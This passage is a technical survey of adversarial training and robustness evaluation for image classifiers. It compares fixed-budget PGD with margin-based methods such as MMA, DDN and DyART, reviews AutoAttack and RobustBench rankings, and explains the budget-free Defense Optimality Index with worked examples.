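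If the budget ε is so large that two training images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and any label a network gives an image in the overlap is wrong for one of them. Even before that point, larger budgets tend to reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. In *SORA*'s tests, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered its method's accuracy on these images from 87.9% to 67.7%.

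Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how the boundary moves during PGD training with a fixed budget of 8/255. They applied one training step to each of two partly trained networks. Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other ended up closer to it, although the step was computed from those same images. The fixed budget may not be the only cause, because a training step under any method averages over many images and can help some at the expense of others.

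### Training on the nearest errors

The alternative is to increase each image's distance to the boundary directly. Let z be the nearest boundary point and g the input gradient of the margin there. If a small parameter update raises the margin at z by δ, the boundary moves away from the image by about δ/‖g‖_dual. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, adding 0.1 to the constant b raises the distance from 0.2 to 0.22, which matches the formula. So a trainer who can find z can increase the distance by lowering the training loss at z.

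Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial (MMA) training stores a perturbation budget for each image. It runs PGD with that budget, searches for the decision boundary along the line from the image through PGD's result, and stores the distance to the boundary as the budget for the next pass. Once that distance exceeds a chosen maximum, training no longer increases it. MMA training still uses PGD, but to solve the minimum-norm problem.

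The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under a combination of 320 PGD attacks at several L∞ budgets. TRADES, another fixed-budget method, adds a robustness term to the ordinary loss.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
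| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

MMA training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy of PGD training at 8/255 and did much better at 16/255. It was also less sensitive to its setting. But TRADES beat MMA training by six points at both 4/255 and 8/255, so at those budgets a better training objective mattered more than replacing the fixed budget.

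Zhang and colleagues also compared FGSM, DDN and Boundary Projection (BP) as sources of training examples in *Walking on the Edge*, running DDN and BP for 20 iterations. The table shows the mean L2 distortion of the strongest attack on each network, counting only attacks that succeeded on nearly every image. The last row comes from a separate test in the same paper, on networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

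| Training examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| FGSM | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| DDN | 2.27 | 0.68 |
| BP | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| PGD | 2.00 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, DDN and BP training more than tripled the distortion that an attacker needs, while FGSM training hardly changed it. PGD training did better still, though BP training did best on MNIST. The weakness of FGSM training therefore seems to come mainly from taking a single step, and the table shows no general advantage from training on examples near the boundary. The training schedules also differed, since the DDN and BP networks for CIFAR-10 started from an ordinary network and trained for 30 more passes, whereas the FGSM network trained from scratch for 200.

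Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a network on SuperDeepFool examples, with at most six iterations per image and L2 distortion capped at 2.6, and compared it with a published network trained on DDN examples. Under the SuperDeepFool attack, the median distortion was 1.01 for their network and 0.73 for the other. Their network was also more accurate without an attack, at 90.8% against 89.0%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, however, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.6 points higher. Both medians were above 0.5, and raising the distortion needed to cause an error from 0.7 to 1.0 does not change accuracy at 0.5. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the advantage was 8.4 points. Both networks were trained on near-boundary examples, so the test doesn't compare that approach with training at a fixed budget.

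### Recent training methods

In 2023, Xu and colleagues proposed DyART, which gives the greatest weight to images with the smallest distances. In *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), Brooks, Davel and Mouton compared DyART with a simpler method that uses the linear estimate of the distance, margin divided by ‖g‖₁. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255.

The best version of the simple method kept 49.3% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. DyART kept 33.5% under APGD and 33.2% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.8%, compared with 83.6% for the simple method. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from computing more accurately how the distance to the boundary depends on the network's parameters. The simple method treats the gradient norm as a constant during training, so the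 network can lower its loss by enlarging its logits without moving the boundary. Very large logits would also explain why the cross-entropy attack failed, since they can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero.

Brooks and colleagues trained no fixed-budget network for comparison, so their study does not settle which approach is better. Other recent methods keep the target-distortion attack but vary how they apply it from image to image. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed budget of 8/255 with a budget for each example based on the network's confidence. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by running PGD only on selected images, such as those with small score margins. Both use the network's outputs as a substitute for distance, but Xu and colleagues warn that a larger score margin doesn't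 always mean a larger distance.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most comparisons of defences fix the budget. The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines FAB, Square and two versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the DLR loss and, in later releases, aiming at particular wrong classes. A network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work differently because some of them fail badly on particular networks, and because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images, so together they succeed on more. The user has no settings to adjust, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

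RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one standard budget per norm, such as 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by then it covered more than 120 models and listed both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described it as a ranking at fixed budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in their study, the two best at 8/255 tied at 67.8%.

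The budgets used in training often match those of the leaderboard. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* uses 8/255 for L∞ and 128/255 (about 0.5) for L2, and describes its settings as common. A network may therefore rank high partly because its training matched the test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* found that robustness did not transfer across budgets.

The choice of attacks can also change the ranking of defences. In a test by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, two L2 defences had the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 67.6%. When SuperDeepFool replaced AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD, the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' network fell to 63.4%, while that of the other defence rose to 68.4%.

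### Rankings that change with the budget

When Scionis and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack ranking at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in L2. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places in L∞.

Some of these moves reflect small differences in accuracy. At the standard L2 budget, the accuracies of the CIFAR-10 defences in eighth to thirteenth place range from 67.3% to 64.2%, so a defence can move five places when its accuracy changes by about three points relative to the others.

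The ranking of two defences can reverse at a larger budget, which a leaderboard with only one budget doesn't show. In L2, a network that Scionis and colleagues label C19 kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard budget, compared with 58.9% for one labelled C9, but C9 was more accurate at a larger budget. Two ImageNet defences change places in the same way under L∞, although one leads by almost nine points at the standard budget.

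### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They first estimate the distance to the nearest error for every image and network, using their 12,000-query ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. For each image, they then take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances give the robustness curve of an imaginary defence, the defence frontier, which matches the best network on every image. A network's score is

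DOI = area under its robustness curve / area under the frontier's curve.

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance if images the network already misclassifies are given a distance of zero. The DOI is therefore a network's mean distance divided by the frontier's.

Suppose network A has distances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on three images, with a mean of 0.6, and network B has 0.4, 0.3 and 2.0, with a mean of 0.9. The frontier's distances are 0.6, 0.6 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.07, so A has a DOI of 0.56 and B has a DOI of 0.84. But at a budget of 0.5, A classifies all three images correctly under attack, and B only one. The DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives a lot of weight to images with large distances.

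Scores also depend on the pool. If a third network with distances of 0.2, 0.2 and 5.0 joins, the frontier's mean rises to 2.07, and the scores of A and B fall to 0.29 and 0.44. Adding networks can change how close a defence seems to the best possible result, but it cannot reverse the order of two defences already in the pool, because their scores have the same denominator. A stronger attack can reverse it, because it changes the distances themselves. Scionis and colleagues fix the pool and publish it so that later scores remain comparable.

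The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for L2, with each network's rank among the 20 in brackets.

| Network | Norm used in training | Accuracy at 0.5 under AutoAttack | DOI, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | L2 | 77.1% (1) | 82.0 (1) |
| C2 | L2 | 73.4% (2) | 70.4 (4) |
| C13 | L2 | 73.3% (3) | 74.2 (2) |
| C19 | L∞ | 71.1% (4) | 59.5 (8) |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2% (14) | 73.9 (3) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% (16) | 60.4 (7) |

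C8 rises from 14th place to third because its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows. Whether it is the better defence depends on which budgets matter to the user. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a network is strong at small or large distortions, and advise users to look at the part of the curve relevant to them. The DOI still requires a choice of norm, and the network with the highest L∞ score, C6, ranks 16th in L2.

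### The case for a fixed budget

A budget defines a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. The claim that a network keeps 60% accuracy against every L∞ change up to 8/255 is precise, and a better attack can refute it. Someone who knows that an attacker can't exceed a certain distortion has little reason to prefer a network that does better against larger distortions. But researchers often choose the budget by convention, and Ding and colleagues point out that budgets meant to allow only invisible changes don't always do so.

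Testing one budget also takes less computation. AutoAttack averaged at most 7,566 queries per image on any of the 30 defences, compared with the 12,000 used for the DOI. But a tester comparing curves can sometimes stop early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence, because further queries can only lower its curve. This assumes that no other attack would lower the established defence's curve much further.

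Fixed budgets also suit exact verification, which is much harder without a ball to restrict the inputs. But some certificates do not need a budget in advance. If the score margin can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance, an image with margin m has no error closer than m/K. For the cat photograph with a margin of 0.5, K = 2 would guarantee the prediction up to a distance of 0.25. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this bound. Computing m/K for every test image gives a lower bound on the whole L2 robustness curve, although the bound is loose when K is much larger than the margin's actual slope near the image.
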